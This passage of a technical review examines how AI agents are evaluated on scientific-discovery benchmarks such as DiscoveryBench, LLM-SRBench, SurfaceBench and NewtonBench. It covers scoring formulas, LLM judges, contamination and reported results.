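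As with the fertiliser plots, the true answers to the synthetic tasks are known. But a language model generated the hypotheses, so they may not resemble those in real science. The July 2024 version of *DiscoveryBench* took similar scores on the real and synthetic tasks as a sign that the synthetic ones captured the complexity of real ones. The ICLR version drops this argument and says that agents that do well on real tasks may not do equally well on synthetic ones. In its results, GPT-4o with ReAct, a scaffold in which the model alternates between reasoning and running code, scores 24.4 on the real tasks and 11.6 on the synthetic ones.

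### The hypothesis match score

GPT-4, the LLM judge, compares the agent's sentence with the reference answer. Under the July 2024 rules, it first splits both into sub-hypotheses, each with its own context, variables and relationship, and then pairs up those whose contexts mean the same thing. The hypothesis match score is

score = 100 × context F1 × average over matched pairs of (variable F1 × relationship accuracy)

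F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of the agent's items that are in the reference and recall R is the share of the reference's items that the agent found. Relationship accuracy is 1 for an exact match, 0.5 if the agent's relationship is broader than the reference's but includes it, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the reference answer for the field plots has two sub-hypotheses. Below 150 kilograms of fertiliser, yield rises with both rainfall and dose, though each extra kilogram adds less than the one before. Above 150 kilograms, yield still rises with rainfall but hardly at all with dose. The agent reports only that "on plots that received less than 150 kilograms, yield depends on the fertiliser dose".

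| Part | What the agent got | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Context | One of two sub-hypotheses: precision 1, recall 1/2 | 0.67 |
| Variables | Yield and dose but not rainfall: precision 1, recall 2/3 | 0.8 |
| Relationship | "Depends on" includes the true relationship but is too broad | 0.5 |
| Product × 100 | | 27 |

Averaging the three parts would give 66. Because they are multiplied instead, small flaws lower the score quickly (0.8 on every part gives 51), and a zero on any part makes the whole score zero. This makes sense when a hypothesis has the right variables but reverses their relationship, because the hypothesis is false. Multiplying is harsher on an answer like this one, which is true but vague and incomplete.

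An agent can average 25 by solving a quarter of the tasks perfectly and failing the rest, or by earning partial credit on most of them, so the average score doesn't show how many tasks it solved.

The ICLR version drops the sub-hypotheses and scores context as either 1 or 0. The agent's answer about the plots would get 40 if the judge considered its context equivalent to the reference's, and 0 if not. The new formula is simpler, but the score depends much more on a single decision by the judge.

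In the makers' examples, the judge accepted different wording but deducted points for missing detail. One question asks in which century house sizes and daggers declined together for the second time. The reference answer is "around 1000 BCE", and the agent scored 100 for answering the 10th century BCE. Another question asks which format software teams use most often to document requirements, based on bootstrapping, which resamples the data to measure uncertainty. The agent correctly answered "notebooks" but scored 50 because it left out the percentage and its confidence interval. The question did not explicitly ask for either, although the task is to give the most specific hypothesis that the data support.

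Two of the benchmark's developers checked the judge's work on 200 examples. It was right 97 per cent of the time when extracting contexts, 99 per cent when matching them, 94 per cent when extracting variables and 99 per cent when rating relationships. If those errors were independent, the judge would make at least one on about one answer in nine. In a separate test, three annotators ranked the two answers in each of 100 pairs by closeness to the reference, and the majority agreed with the score's ranking for 95 pairs. The judge seems good at comparing an answer with the reference, but neither test checked whether the reference was right.

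### The 2024 scores and the guess without data

The table gives scores on the real tasks from both versions of the paper. CodeGen writes all its code in one go, and DataVoyager divides the work among a planner, a programmer, an analyst and a critic.

| Set-up | GPT-4o, July 2024 | GPT-4o, ICLR | Llama-3 70B, July 2024 | Llama-3 70B, ICLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess without data | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
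| CodeGen | 15.5 | 20.9 | 12.1 | 18.9 |
| ReAct | 15.4 | 24.4 | 13.5 | 18.4 |
| DataVoyager | 15.4 | 20.8 | 11.5 | 11.6 |
| CodeGen told its score between attempts | 24.5 | 24.6 | 22.5 | 22.5 |

In the last row, the agent receives its hypothesis match score after each attempt, writes a reflection on what went wrong and tries again, up to three times. In the July version, this raised GPT-4o's score from 15.5 to 24.5. In the ICLR version, the gain was under four points, and ReAct scored almost as high without feedback.

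Scientists don't get this kind of feedback, because the score is based on a reference answer that a real investigation doesn't have. An agent that scores zero learns to abandon its claim, even if the data support it. On the synthetic tasks, feedback raised Llama-3's score from 10.9 to 23.2 but GPT-4o's only from 14.1 to 15.7. The weaker model's large gain probably came more from repeated guessing than from better analysis.

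The first row is more troubling because Llama-3 scored 11.5 after seeing only the question and a description of the dataset. With the data, it scored between 11.5 and 13.5 in the July version, so opening the files and running code raised its score by at most two points. The ICLR version shows a larger gain for two of the three ordinary scaffolds. However, its no-data scores are identical to July's despite the new formula, so the makers may not have rescored those runs.

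One explanation is contamination. Llama-3 may have learned the findings in training, since most of the source papers are highly cited and several use famous public datasets. Lenient scoring could also explain the result. The question about college degrees already supplies the context and the variables. A model can repeat them, add that socioeconomic status "affects" degree completion differently for women and men, and score 50 if the judge accepts this as a broader version of the correct answer. A lucky guess about the direction could score higher.

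The no-data score can't distinguish between these explanations. The test was run only on the real tasks. Running it on the synthetic tasks would help, because no paper reports their results, although common sense would sometimes be enough to guess the hypothesis, since a language model wrote the hypotheses to be plausible. GPT-4o's score of zero doesn't rule out contamination, because the model refused to guess.

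The makers argue that scoring only the final answer is enough because an agent might guess that a correlation is positive but could not guess the exact coefficient. They also argue that low scores show that shortcuts don't work. But an agent can earn half marks for identifying the relationship without the coefficient, and a low average shows only that shortcuts rarely earn full marks.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Scientific Discovery Environments for Turn-Level Agentic RL*, point out that a reward based on the final answer is the same for a careful analysis and a shortcut that reaches the same result. They train agents on tasks with a hidden map of the necessary steps, such as inspecting the data, fitting a model and checking it. In a four-step task, an agent earns a fifth of the reward for each step that a program verifies. It earns the last fifth for its final submission,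 but only if it has completed all four steps, so a guess without any analysis earns nothing. A drawback is that agents get no credit for a turn in which they sensibly combine two steps in one block of code.

### What makes a hypothesis hard to find

In 2024, agents did best when they were given the context and variables and had to find only the relationship. The benchmark's makers attribute this to the search being much smaller than when an agent must find the context or the variables.

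*Agentics 2.0* (Gliozzo, Lee and Defosse, 2026), which tests a new programming framework on DiscoveryBench, finds a different order of difficulty. All four of its agents did best on questions that hide the context and worst on questions that hide a variable. One agent, which reads the tables directly instead of analysing them with code, scored 27.9 on context questions and 6.6 on variable questions. The scoring formula may explain part of this gap. A question that hides the context states the relationship, so the agent can copy it. An agent that picks the wrong variable loses marks for variables and usually for the relationship too, because the judge looks for the relationship between the variables in the reference answer.

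Scores also fell as analyses got longer, and were already much lower for analyses of 10 to 20 steps than for those with fewer than 10. The type of analysis mattered too. In the July version, the best agent without feedback scored 55 on tasks that involved correlation analysis, 18 on those with summary statistics, and zero on those with spatial analysis, pollen dating or ecological modelling. Longer analyses probably use specialised methods more often, so the results don't show how much of the drop is due to length alone.

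Some datasets are so small that an agent hardly needs to analyse them. One set of World Bank tasks uses six files with two rows and two columns each. The table-reading agent was competitive on these tasks without fitting any model, but it solved none of the problems from three survey datasets with roughly 9,000 to 13,000 rows.

Added domain knowledge raised the score of DataVoyager, running on GPT-4, from 9.9 to 25.4 on DiscoveryBench's archaeology tasks, according to the ICLR version of the paper. The July 2024 version reports an improvement from 9.9 with the knowledge to 17.5 without it. It evidently swapped the labels, but even with that corrected, its higher score is about eight points below the ICLR figure. Expert advice barely helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet on ScienceAgentBench. The DiscoveryBench team wrote its hints specifically for tasks that had needed a lot of archaeological knowledge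 during data collection, which may be why they helped more.

### Scores since 2024

In 2025, Bragg and colleagues tested newer models on the 239 real test tasks. Smolagents Coder, the second scaffold in the table, has the model write each action as code.

| Model (2025 tests) | ReAct | Smolagents Coder |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 33.7 | not reported |
| GPT-5 | 30.5 | 26.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 30.5 | 28.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.2 | 28.8 |
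| GPT-4o | 13.2 | 17.8 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 5.9 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9 | 24.7 |

o3 had the best score, 33.7, and cost about four cents per task. The 95 per cent confidence interval for that score is plus or minus 5.1 points, so o3's lead over GPT-5 could easily be chance. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the calculation treats the tasks as independent although about 100 of them share one source paper. Results from a single scaffold can also be misleading. Gemini 2.5 Flash came last with ReAct but beat GPT-4o by seven points with Smolagents Coder.

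GPT-4o's 13.2 with ReAct is much lower than the 24.4 in the ICLR paper, probably because the scoring formulas differ. Gliozzo and colleagues followed AstaBench's evaluation procedure, which they describe as splitting answers into sub-hypotheses. This is the July 2024 method, under which GPT-4o scored 15.4 with ReAct. The best score under this method roughly doubled between mid-2024 and 2025.

Gliozzo and colleagues then reached 37.27 in March 2026 with an agent that collects evidence from the tables directly and from ReAct runs, and combines it into one answer. They ran each agent at least five times, using Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4.1, with GPT-4o as the judge. They used only 186 of the real tasks, leaving out one of the two meta-science datasets and two other problems, so their score isn't directly comparable with o3's, which was 3.6 points lower. But their runs of plain ReAct scored close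 to the published AstaBench results, which suggests that the smaller task set was not much easier.

Later results are harder to compare. Xu and colleagues report that their trained model, SciDisco-14B, reached the state of the art on benchmarks of hypothesis-driven data analysis in July 2026. *PersonaScienceBench* (Wu, Zhang et al., 2026) tested 23 model configurations on 40 DiscoveryBench tasks and 160 tasks from four other benchmarks, and let the agents consult a simulated researcher. When the researcher had no assigned personality, Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 51.0, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 49.5, and GPT-6 Astra, at low reasoning effort, averaged 44.9. These averages weight the five benchmarks equally, so they aren't DiscoveryBench scores. The separate scores from 2025 and early 2026 come from models that newer ones have surpassed, so they probably understate what current agents could do.

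None of the AstaBench runs on DiscoveryBench repeated the no-data test, so it is unclear how much of o3's score of 33.7 a model could get by guessing. The risk of contamination has also grown, because the tasks have been public since 2024.

### Does each question have only one answer?

An agent could score zero for a finding that is true and well supported by the data because it differs from the reference. *Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that reference matching in general undervalues plausible hypotheses outside the reference set. The DiscoveryBench paper, however, says its questions were designed to ensure that each leads to only one answer, the target hypothesis.

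For some questions, that reply is enough. If the question is how fertiliser relates to yield, and the agent reports that yield rises with rainfall, a score of zero is fair because the agent has found a real effect but has not answered the question.

The reply fails for the Catalonia question, the makers' main example. It asks how urban land use affected the invasion of "different types of introduced plants". The data cover three types: garden plants, farm and forestry plants, and plants that people introduced by accident. The reference answer is that urban land use favoured farm and forestry plants over garden plants. An agent that correctly compared garden plants with accidentally introduced plants would also have answered the question. But the makers count the two plant types in the reference answer as part of its context, so the judge could find that the contexts differ and give the agent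 zero.

The makers also describe an agent that scored zero on a question about the relationship between how fast body elongation evolves in freshwater fish and how fast new species form. The agent reported a strong positive relationship that explained about 18 per cent of the variation. The reference answer is that there is no significant relationship, because the effect disappears in a regression that includes other predictors. The makers blame the agent for settling for a simple analysis, and a careful biologist would probably have looked further. But the agent wasn't asked to account for other factors, and the two answers can both be true.

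The semantic tree allows more than one answer. If a galaxy file includes every column and the question is which variables explain visibility, "distance and colour" and "distance, size and density" are both correct. If the reference answer is "distance and colour", an agent that gives the other answer gets a variable F1 of 0.57, counting visibility as one of the variables, and may get zero for the relationship because it never mentions colour.

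The one-answer reply is therefore most convincing when the question names two variables and asks only about the direction of a simple relationship, and weakest when the variables are hidden or the result depends on what else the analysis includes. No one knows how often good answers score zero. To find out, experts would have to check zero-scoring answers against the data, but the benchmark makers' annotators compared answers only with the reference.

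Zhong and colleagues offer some indirect evidence that references aren't always the best available answers. They gave 15 models background facts from source documents, with the conclusions removed, and asked for hypotheses worth investigating. An LLM judge then compared the models' hypotheses in pairs, with the source documents' own hypotheses included anonymously. The source hypotheses came fourth overall, behind Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and ninth of 16 in social science. But the judge may just have preferred the models' writing style, and a hypothesis can look promising and still be false. DiscoveryBench, by contrast, has data that can be used to test whether a hypothesis is true.

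The references may also contain plain mistakes. DiscoveryBench's makers asked economists with PhDs to check the economics and sociology tasks, and relied on their own expertise for machine-learning engineering. The benchmark doesn't appear to have had an independent audit, but evidence from ScienceAgentBench suggests that one would be worthwhile. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) lists 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench's 102 tasks, and its makers confirmed them all. Some defects made a task impossible to solve, and others caused the scoring code to reject correct solutions. A similar rate in DiscoveryBench would mean about 28 defects in the test set. By comparison, o3's lead over GPT-5 is equivalent to about eight perfectly answered tasks.

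Some newer benchmarks do not rely on a single reference answer per question. *TruthInsightBench* gives credit for null results and counterexamples as well as positive findings, and *Searching for What Matters* (2026) has agents look for several hypotheses in the same dataset.

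## Recovering an equation from fixed data

Equations are easier to grade objectively than sentences, because a script can compare an equation's predictions with measured values, and algebra can often show whether two equations are the same. In the benchmarks below, the agent gets a table of numbers, usually with a description of the variables, and must find the underlying formula without collecting more data. Researchers still disagree about what counts as finding the formula.

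### How the search works

Symbolic regression treats a formula as a tree, with operations at the branching points and variables or constants at the tips. The formula x − x³/6 has seven nodes: a subtraction, a division, a power, two x's and the numbers 3 and 6. The number of possible trees grows very rapidly with their size, and no known method finds the best formula quickly in every case.

Traditional programs such as PySR, which alter and recombine trees at random, make no use of what the variables mean. Shojaee, Meidani and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-SR*, replaced the random changes with a language model. Their method repeats three steps:

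1. The model reads a description of the problem and some of the best formulas so far, then writes new ones as short Python functions with placeholders for the constants.
2. A numerical optimiser fits the constants to the data.
3. The program scores each formula by its squared error and stores the good ones as examples for the next round.

The model can propose exponential decay for a chemical reaction because its training data included text about reactions, whereas a random search would have to find it by chance.

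### Formulas that models already know

The same knowledge spoils the older test sets. Given variables described as two masses, a distance and a gravitational force, a model can write Newton's law without looking at the data. The Feynman problems, which SRBench and SRSD reuse, are textbook laws of this kind. SRSD's more realistic data don't help, because a model that can recall the formula doesn't need the data. SRBench also has datasets with no scientific description, where a model can't recall the formula but can't apply its scientific knowledge either.

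The LLM-SR team used two measures to check whether models were reciting equations from memory. The first was perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about each successive piece of a text. Mixtral-8x7B had lower perplexity on the Feynman problems than on new problems the team had designed. The second was the error during searches with GPT-3.5. On the Feynman problems, it became low in fewer than 20 rounds, falling more sharply than on the new ones.

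Neither result is conclusive, because simple formulas are also more predictable and quicker to find. Shojaee and colleagues later addressed part of this objection by rewriting Feynman laws in unfamiliar forms and comparing them with original laws of similar length. Averaged over all methods and models, the unfamiliar forms were much harder to find, even among formulas with 15 nodes or fewer. Length can't explain that gap, but the rewritten laws may contain more roots and quotients, which could be harder to find for other reasons.

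Current models have also memorized formulas that are not in textbooks. Huang and colleagues tested whether fourteen models could reproduce formulas from research papers given only a description of the variables. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest rate, at 44.1 per cent. When ten models were given the same test on Feynman formulas, they reproduced a substantially higher share.

### Two ways to make an equation unfamiliar

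LLM-SRBench, which Shojaee and colleagues built in response, has 239 problems. For the 111 in its LSR-Transform set, they took a Feynman law and solved it for a different variable. One law gives the energy of an oscillator:

E = ¼ m(ω² + ω₀²)x²

The agent may instead have to find the frequency ω from the energy and the other quantities:

ω = √(4E/(mx²) − ω₀²)

The physics is the same, but this form is much less common.

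Making each input in turn the new target produced 471 candidates. An algebra program could not solve 53 of them. The team dropped another 307 because they were much more complex than the original Feynman equations, and the problems were meant to be hard because they were unfamiliar. Shojaee and colleagues also report excluding problems that Llama 3.1 8B could solve without data, but 471 − 53 − 307 already gives the benchmark's 111 problems, so by the published counts this filter removed nothing. The filter was weak in any case, since Llama still got about four of the 111 formulas right when the team later ran models without data, and GPT-4o-mini got eight. A late-2026 model that can recall the law and do the algebra would probably get many more.

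The other 128 problems, called LSR-Synth, combine standard scientific terms with invented ones. They cover chemical reactions (36 problems), population growth (24), oscillators (43) and the stretching of materials (25). GPT-4o wrote both kinds of term. For the rate at which a chemical with concentration A reacts, a standard term is −kA and an invented one is

kA²/(1 + βA⁴)

Other invented terms for reactions include sin(√A) and cos(log(A + 1)).

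A numerical solver had to solve each equation, and the team rejected solutions that diverged, stayed constant or nearly duplicated another problem's. GPT-4o, which had invented the terms, then made the only check on whether each equation was new for its field. Finally, two subject experts checked the equations and plots of their data for plausibility.

Each LSR-Synth problem has 5,000 evenly spaced data points. For systems that change over time, the last 500 points are out-of-domain data, and the agent works with the earlier ones. For the materials problems, the team split the points by temperature instead.

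### Measuring fit and form

Shojaee and colleagues use two measures of data fidelity. An equation passes accuracy to tolerance if its largest relative error on the test data is no more than a chosen limit τ:

max |predicted − true| / |true| ≤ τ

Papers set τ at 10, 1 or 0.1 per cent. A single bad point is enough to fail an equation. Normalised mean squared error (NMSE) is more forgiving:

NMSE = Σ(predicted − true)² / Σ(true − mean of true)²

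A perfect formula scores 0, and one that always predicts the average scores 1.

To measure symbolic accuracy, a script replaces the constants with placeholders, and GPT-4o then compares the agent's equation with the true one. Two of the researchers also judged 130 cases and agreed with GPT-4o on 123, or 94.6 per cent. The 5.4 per cent disagreement rate is small next to a score of 50 per cent but serious for a method that scores only 5 per cent.

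Suppose the true law is y = sin x and the data cover only x from 0 to 0.5. In that range, the formula x − x³/6, an example that also appears in *L2G-SR* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), is never off by more than about 0.05 per cent. Its NMSE is about 0.0000003, and it passes at even the strictest tolerance. At x = 1.05 it is off by 1.2 per cent and fails at the 1 per cent tolerance. At x = 3 it gives −1.5, while sin x is 0.14. The formula therefore has excellent data fidelity in range but fails on out-of-domain data. It also fails on symbolic accuracy because it is a polynomial rather than a sine function.

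More data from the same range might not help. If each measurement had a random error of 1 per cent, a thousand points between 0 and 0.5 would not be enough to reliably tell the two formulas apart. An agent would need data from a wider range, or a reason to expect a wave.

A formula can also have the right form but fit the data poorly. For example, exp(1.05x) matches exp(x) once placeholders replace the constants, but at x = 10 its value is 65 per cent too high.

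### Scores from 2025 to late 2026

The first results, from 2025, came from GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, with 1,000 model calls per problem. LLM-SR with GPT-4o-mini had the best symbolic accuracy on LSR-Transform, at 31.5 per cent. No method reached 14 per cent on LSR-Synth as a whole when each field is weighted by its number of problems. Shojaee and colleagues give 28.1 per cent as the best result on LSR-Synth, but their detailed results show that this figure covers only the 25 materials problems, of which a method called LaSR solved seven.

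These results include real cases like the sine example. On the materials problems, LLM-SR with Llama fitted 88 per cent of the equations to within 10 per cent, but recovered the form of only about 4 per cent. Averaged over the LSR-Synth problems, methods with higher symbolic accuracy also extrapolated better, which the team takes as support for its judge. But a pattern among averages doesn't show that a particular formula that extrapolates well has the right form.

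Three papers from 2026 report much better fits with the same small Llama model. *Deliberate Evolution* (Pang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) added a memory of successful edits to the search, along with tools to diagnose why a formula fails, such as a check for waves in the remaining error. *A-SR* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divided the work among four roles that propose, analyse, simplify and review formulas. The table shows the percentage of problems solved at the 1 per cent tolerance, excluding the worst 5 per cent of data points for each problem.

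| Method, with Llama 3.1 8B | LSR-Transform | Physics | Materials | Chemistry | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-SR (2024 method) | 34.2 | 6.8 | 60.0 | 16.7 | 12.5 |
| Deliberate Evolution, June 2026 | 36.0 | 11.4 | 64.0 | 11.1 | 16.7 |
| A-SR, August 2026 | 40.5 | 27.3 | 84.0 | 31.9 | 50.0 |
| L2G-SR, October 2026 | 43.5 | 89.4 | 100.0 | 85.1 | 68.1 |

The average over the four LSR-Synth fields rose from 26 per cent in June to 86 per cent in October. L2G-SR guides its search by both error and structure. A separate network, trained on 91.9 million pairs of formulas, uses the data and a candidate formula to estimate how many edits separate the candidate from the unknown true formula. The training set excluded pairs whose structure matched any equation in the benchmark. Half the search rounds start from the candidate with the lowest error, and half from the one that the network rates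 closest in structure to the true formula.

One physics problem shows why the structural estimate helps. In round 57, the search started from a formula with an NMSE of 1.019, no better than guessing the average, although another candidate had an NMSE of 0.048. The network had rated the worse-fitting formula as closer in structure to the true equation, and a revision of it reached an NMSE of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵. With prediction error in place of the structural estimate, L2G-SR's physics score fell from 89.4 to 74.2 per cent. That is still far above A-SR's 27.3 per cent, so most of L2G-SR's lead in physics came from something other than the structural estimate.

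The L2G-SR paper reports edit distance instead of symbolic accuracy, so it is unclear how many true equations L2G-SR recovered. On physics, the distance between the final and true formulas averaged 0.24 of the true formula's size, so many formulas that fit to within 1 per cent probably still had the wrong form. The distance also ignores the values of exponents, so x² and x³ count as identical.

All these methods ran on small models, and none of the three papers tests the leading models of late 2026 on LLM-SRBench. The closest evidence comes from SciLaws-Bench, where Huang and colleagues gave such models fixed sets of real scientific data. A score of 50 means the agent's formula fits held-out data as well as the best published one. On most error measures, a formula with half the published one's error scores 75. GPT-6 averaged 51.3, roughly matching the best published formulas, while Claude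 Opus 5.5 averaged 48.9 and GPT-4o-mini 20.6.

The models beat the published formula on 36 per cent of the tasks where none of them could recall it, but on only 12 per cent of those where all of them could. A model that remembers a formula may submit it unchanged, which can only tie. Famous formulas may also be harder to improve on.

How well a formula fit the data was a poor indicator of whether it made scientific sense. Huang and colleagues checked each formula against constraints from the literature, then compared pairs of models on the same task. The model with the better fit also had the better validity score in 53.6 per cent of pairs, counting ties as half, where chance would give 50 per cent. On a nuclear physics task, one model's best-fitting formula contained a resonance peak that doesn't exist. EurekaBench shows a similar gap between prediction and explanation.

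### Why published figures disagree

Two papers report very different scores for direct prompting of Llama 3.1 8B on LSR-Transform. In the original paper, it passed 1.8 per cent of problems at the 10 per cent tolerance. In Pang and colleagues' results, a direct-prompting baseline called LLMDirect passed 34.2 per cent with the same model at the 1 per cent tolerance. A stricter tolerance can't raise the score, so the two teams must have run or scored direct prompting differently.

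The formula that Shojaee and colleagues print takes the largest error over all test points, while the three 2026 papers drop the worst 5 per cent of points. There is good reason to drop them, because an oscillator passes through zero, where a tiny absolute error becomes an enormous relative one. But dropping them can also let wrong formulas pass. For example, if test points are spread evenly from 0 to 1.05, x − x³/6 fails as an approximation of sin x at the 1 per cent tolerance, but passes once the worst 5 per cent of points are removed.

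The scores also come from different data. In their main results, Zhao and colleagues average A-SR's performance on training and validation data. The L2G-SR paper copies those figures into a table next to L2G-SR's results on test data. This mismatch can't fully explain a lead of more than 60 points in physics, but smaller differences in the table mean little. The L2G-SR team also counts 240 problems, while Shojaee and colleagues count 239.

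Scores also depend on the tolerance. In *RISR* (2026), a search using the language model alone solved 7.75 per cent of problems at the 1 per cent tolerance and none at 0.1 per cent. *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (Saveliev, Holt and colleagues, 2026) uses the name of the 10 per cent tolerance test for a different measure, the share of runs with an NMSE below 0.1. A straight line fitted to sin x between 0 and 1.57 would pass, with an NMSE of 0.04.

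Saveliev and colleagues also found a fault in the way judges score symbolic accuracy. *LLM-Based Scientific Equation Discovery via Physics-Informed Token-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the judge's task as deciding whether some choice of parameters makes the agent's equation match the true one. When Saveliev and colleagues read the judge's logs, they found that it often changed the constants in the true equation instead. Suppose that the true rate of a reaction is

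−k₁A + k₂A²/(1 + βA⁴)

and the agent answers −kA. If the judge sets k₂ to zero, the invented term disappears and the answer looks correct. This mistake is especially damaging on LSR-Synth, where the invented term is the part that a model can't recall from a textbook.

Saveliev and colleagues told their judge, GPT-5, not to alter the true equation. With GPT-4o-mini writing the formulas, the seven methods they tested had symbolic accuracies between 0 and 5.6 per cent on LSR-Synth. LLM-SR scored 1.4 per cent, compared with about 13.5 per cent with the same model in the original study. The stricter judge may not account for the whole drop, because they also limited each run to about 300,000 tokens, while the original study allowed 1,000 calls. Rescoring the original answers with the corrected instruction would separate the two causes, but nobody has done this.

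A judge that follows the corrected instruction literally would still have to accept a long formula that contains the true terms and several useless ones, because some choice of parameters, with the useless coefficients at zero, makes it match the true equation. It would be fairer to keep the fitted constants in the formula, remove terms that contribute almost nothing, and compare the result with the true equation.

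### One surface, many equations

Even a perfect judge needs a rule for when two equations describe the same thing. A sphere of radius R can be written as

x² + y² + z² = R²

or as z = ±√(R² − x² − y²), or as three separate formulas for x, y and z in terms of two angles. All three describe the same points, but a comparison of their symbols would find little in common.

*SurfaceBench* (Kabra, Kriplani et al., 2025) contains 183 tasks in which an agent receives points sampled from a three-dimensional surface and must find the surface's equation. A program then samples points from the agent's surface and measures how far they lie from the true one in two ways. The Chamfer distance averages the squared distance from each point to the nearest point on the other surface, in both directions. The Hausdorff distance is the largest distance from any point to the nearest point on the other surface. If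 the true surface is a sphere and the agent's equation gives the same sphere with one thin spike, the spike barely raises the Chamfer distance, but the Hausdorff distance is roughly the spike's length.

Before measuring, the program shifts, rotates and rescales the surfaces to line them up. A sphere with the wrong radius can therefore get a perfect score. That is reasonable if only the shape matters, but in a physical law the radius may be the quantity a scientist wants.

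Different methods do better on the geometric and symbolic scores. On surfaces with a formula for z in terms of x and y, OpenEvolve, a language-model method running on GPT-4o-mini, had a symbolic accuracy of 50 per cent and an average Chamfer distance of 2.69. PySR, which uses no language model, had a symbolic accuracy of 25 per cent but a much smaller distance of 0.13. Kabra and colleagues conclude that language models often find the right family of functions but fit its constants badly. Exact recovery, which allows only trivial differences in notation, was rare over all tasks, at 4 per cent with language models and 6 per cent without. These tests used small models, so the figures may understate what current ones can do.

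Measuring the distance between surfaces solves the problem of equivalent notation, but as in the sine example, two different surfaces can be very close over the sampled region and diverge outside it. When Kabra and colleagues fitted surfaces on inputs from −5 to 5 and tested them between 5 and 10 in either direction, methods that had done well in the original range often did much worse.

### Is recovering an invented equation discovery?

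The main argument for invented equations is that the benchmark's makers know the true formula and no paper contains it. They can therefore tell a correct law from a good approximation, and can also measure things about a search that they could not measure with real data. For example, the L2G-SR team could measure whether its network led the search towards the true structure only because it knew that structure. NewtonBench alters known physical laws for similar reasons. Invented terms also resemble one real kind of discovery, in which scientists keep an accepted law and add a correction.

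But real corrections usually have a cause. A chemist who sees a reaction slow down at high concentration might suspect that a catalyst is saturated, and that idea suggests a formula. Nothing about a reaction suggests sin(√A), and cos(log(A + 1)) doesn't even make sense with ordinary units, because it adds a pure number to a concentration. Scientific knowledge can help an agent find the standard terms in such an equation, but finding the invented one is mostly curve fitting. LSR-Transform has a different limitation. As Shojaee and colleagues acknowledge, its purpose is not to discover new equations, since each of its equations follows from a known law by algebra.

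The invented problems are also unusually clean. The makers have already chosen the relevant variables, and the solver's output has almost no noise. A-SR's results on four other problems, from the LLM-SR paper, suggest that this matters, because its advantage over PySR was much smaller on real data. With GPT-3.5, A-SR reached an NMSE of 0.00000018 on an invented oscillator, about 5,000 times lower than PySR's. On measurements from stretched aluminium, its NMSE was 0.020 and PySR's was 0.033. A single real dataset can't show how general this difference is.

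*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) calls equation discovery by language models "far from solved" and asks for tests on novel systems. Its evidence includes the low symbolic accuracies of 2025. Results from 2026 have surpassed the 2025 scores for fitting the data, but they don't yet show the same progress on recovering the equation's form. High scores on invented equations are good evidence that a method can search clean data well once someone has chosen the variables, but much weaker evidence that it could find a new law of nature.

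An equation can also lead to a discovery without being the true law. Saveliev and colleagues used their method with OpenAI's o3 to find an equation that predicts how strongly an enzyme pauses as it copies human DNA into RNA. The equation's terms for DNA methylation, a chemical mark, had an overall negative effect, which suggested that methylation suppresses pausing. The team treated human cancer cells with a drug that removes these marks, and pauses became more frequent and stronger in both biological replicates. People chose which term to follow up and designed the experiment. The equation was only an approximation, and it could not have been scored on symbolic accuracy because nobody knows the true formula.

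## Discovering laws by choosing experiments

Sometimes no analysis of a fixed table can show which of two formulas is right. On the field plots, the fourth-degree polynomial and the true rule are so close at doses up to 200 kilograms that even hundreds more plots at those doses would barely help to tell them apart. An agent that can order one new plot at 400 kilograms will know which is right after one harvest, because with 500 millimetres of rain the polynomial predicts minus 6.5 tonnes at that dose and the true rule predicts 6.0.

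Murphy (2026), in *Model Discovery Agent*, uses a standard measure of how informative a possible experiment is:

I(M; Y | D)

Here M is the correct hypothesis, Y is the outcome of the experiment and D is the data so far. The expression gives the expected reduction in uncertainty about M from observing Y. If two candidate formulas are equally likely, a plot gives 0 bits when both predict the same yield and 1 bit when the result shows for certain which formula is correct. The plot at 400 kilograms gives almost exactly 1 bit when the rival formula is the polynomial. A closer rival replaces one term of the true rule, 3 × (1 − e^(−dose/50)), with 3.7 × dose/(dose + 45). It predicts 6.3 tonnes at 400 kilograms, while the true rule predicts 6.0, and this difference is only about as large as the random scatter. The same plot then gives about a fifth of a bit, so the agent would need several such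 plots to distinguish the two formulas.

Real experiments take time and money, and many benchmark makers therefore limit the number an agent can run. An agent can then fail by collecting data that can't distinguish between the candidate laws, or by misinterpreting data that can. A single success rate doesn't show which happened.

### Familiar laws with changed formulas

For NewtonBench, Zheng and colleagues took 12 known laws, each from a different area of physics, and changed their operators or exponents so a model can't recite the answer. For example, gravity might weaken with the 1.5th power of distance instead of the square. They also changed the units of each law's constant so the equation still makes physical sense. Easy laws have one or two changes, and the medium and hard levels each add one or two more.

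This gave 108 altered laws, each of which appears in three settings, for a total of 324 tasks. In the simplest setting, the agent chooses two masses and a distance and is shown the force. In the other two, the altered law is one part of a larger system. The agent might see only how objects move and have to work out the force using other equations it is given. It passes if its formula has the right form, whatever the values of the constants.

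In 2025 tests without code, GPT-5 found 75.9 per cent of the laws, Gemini 2.5 Pro found 65.4 per cent, and GPT-4.1, which does not reason at length before answering, found 5.8 per cent. GPT-5's score fell from 90.3 per cent on easy laws in the simplest setting to 40.3 per cent on hard laws in the most complex one, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 96.5 to 16.7 per cent.

A code interpreter raised GPT-4.1's score to 18.9 per cent but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 50.6 to 40.9. Zheng and colleagues think weaker models used code for arithmetic they would otherwise have got wrong, while stronger ones used it to fit curves and settled too early on a good-enough formula. GPT-5-mini used 69 per cent of its code to fit functions. Gemini 2.5 Flash also used fewer phrases such as "what if" in its reasoning when it had code, although Zheng and colleagues call this evidence suggestive rather than causal.

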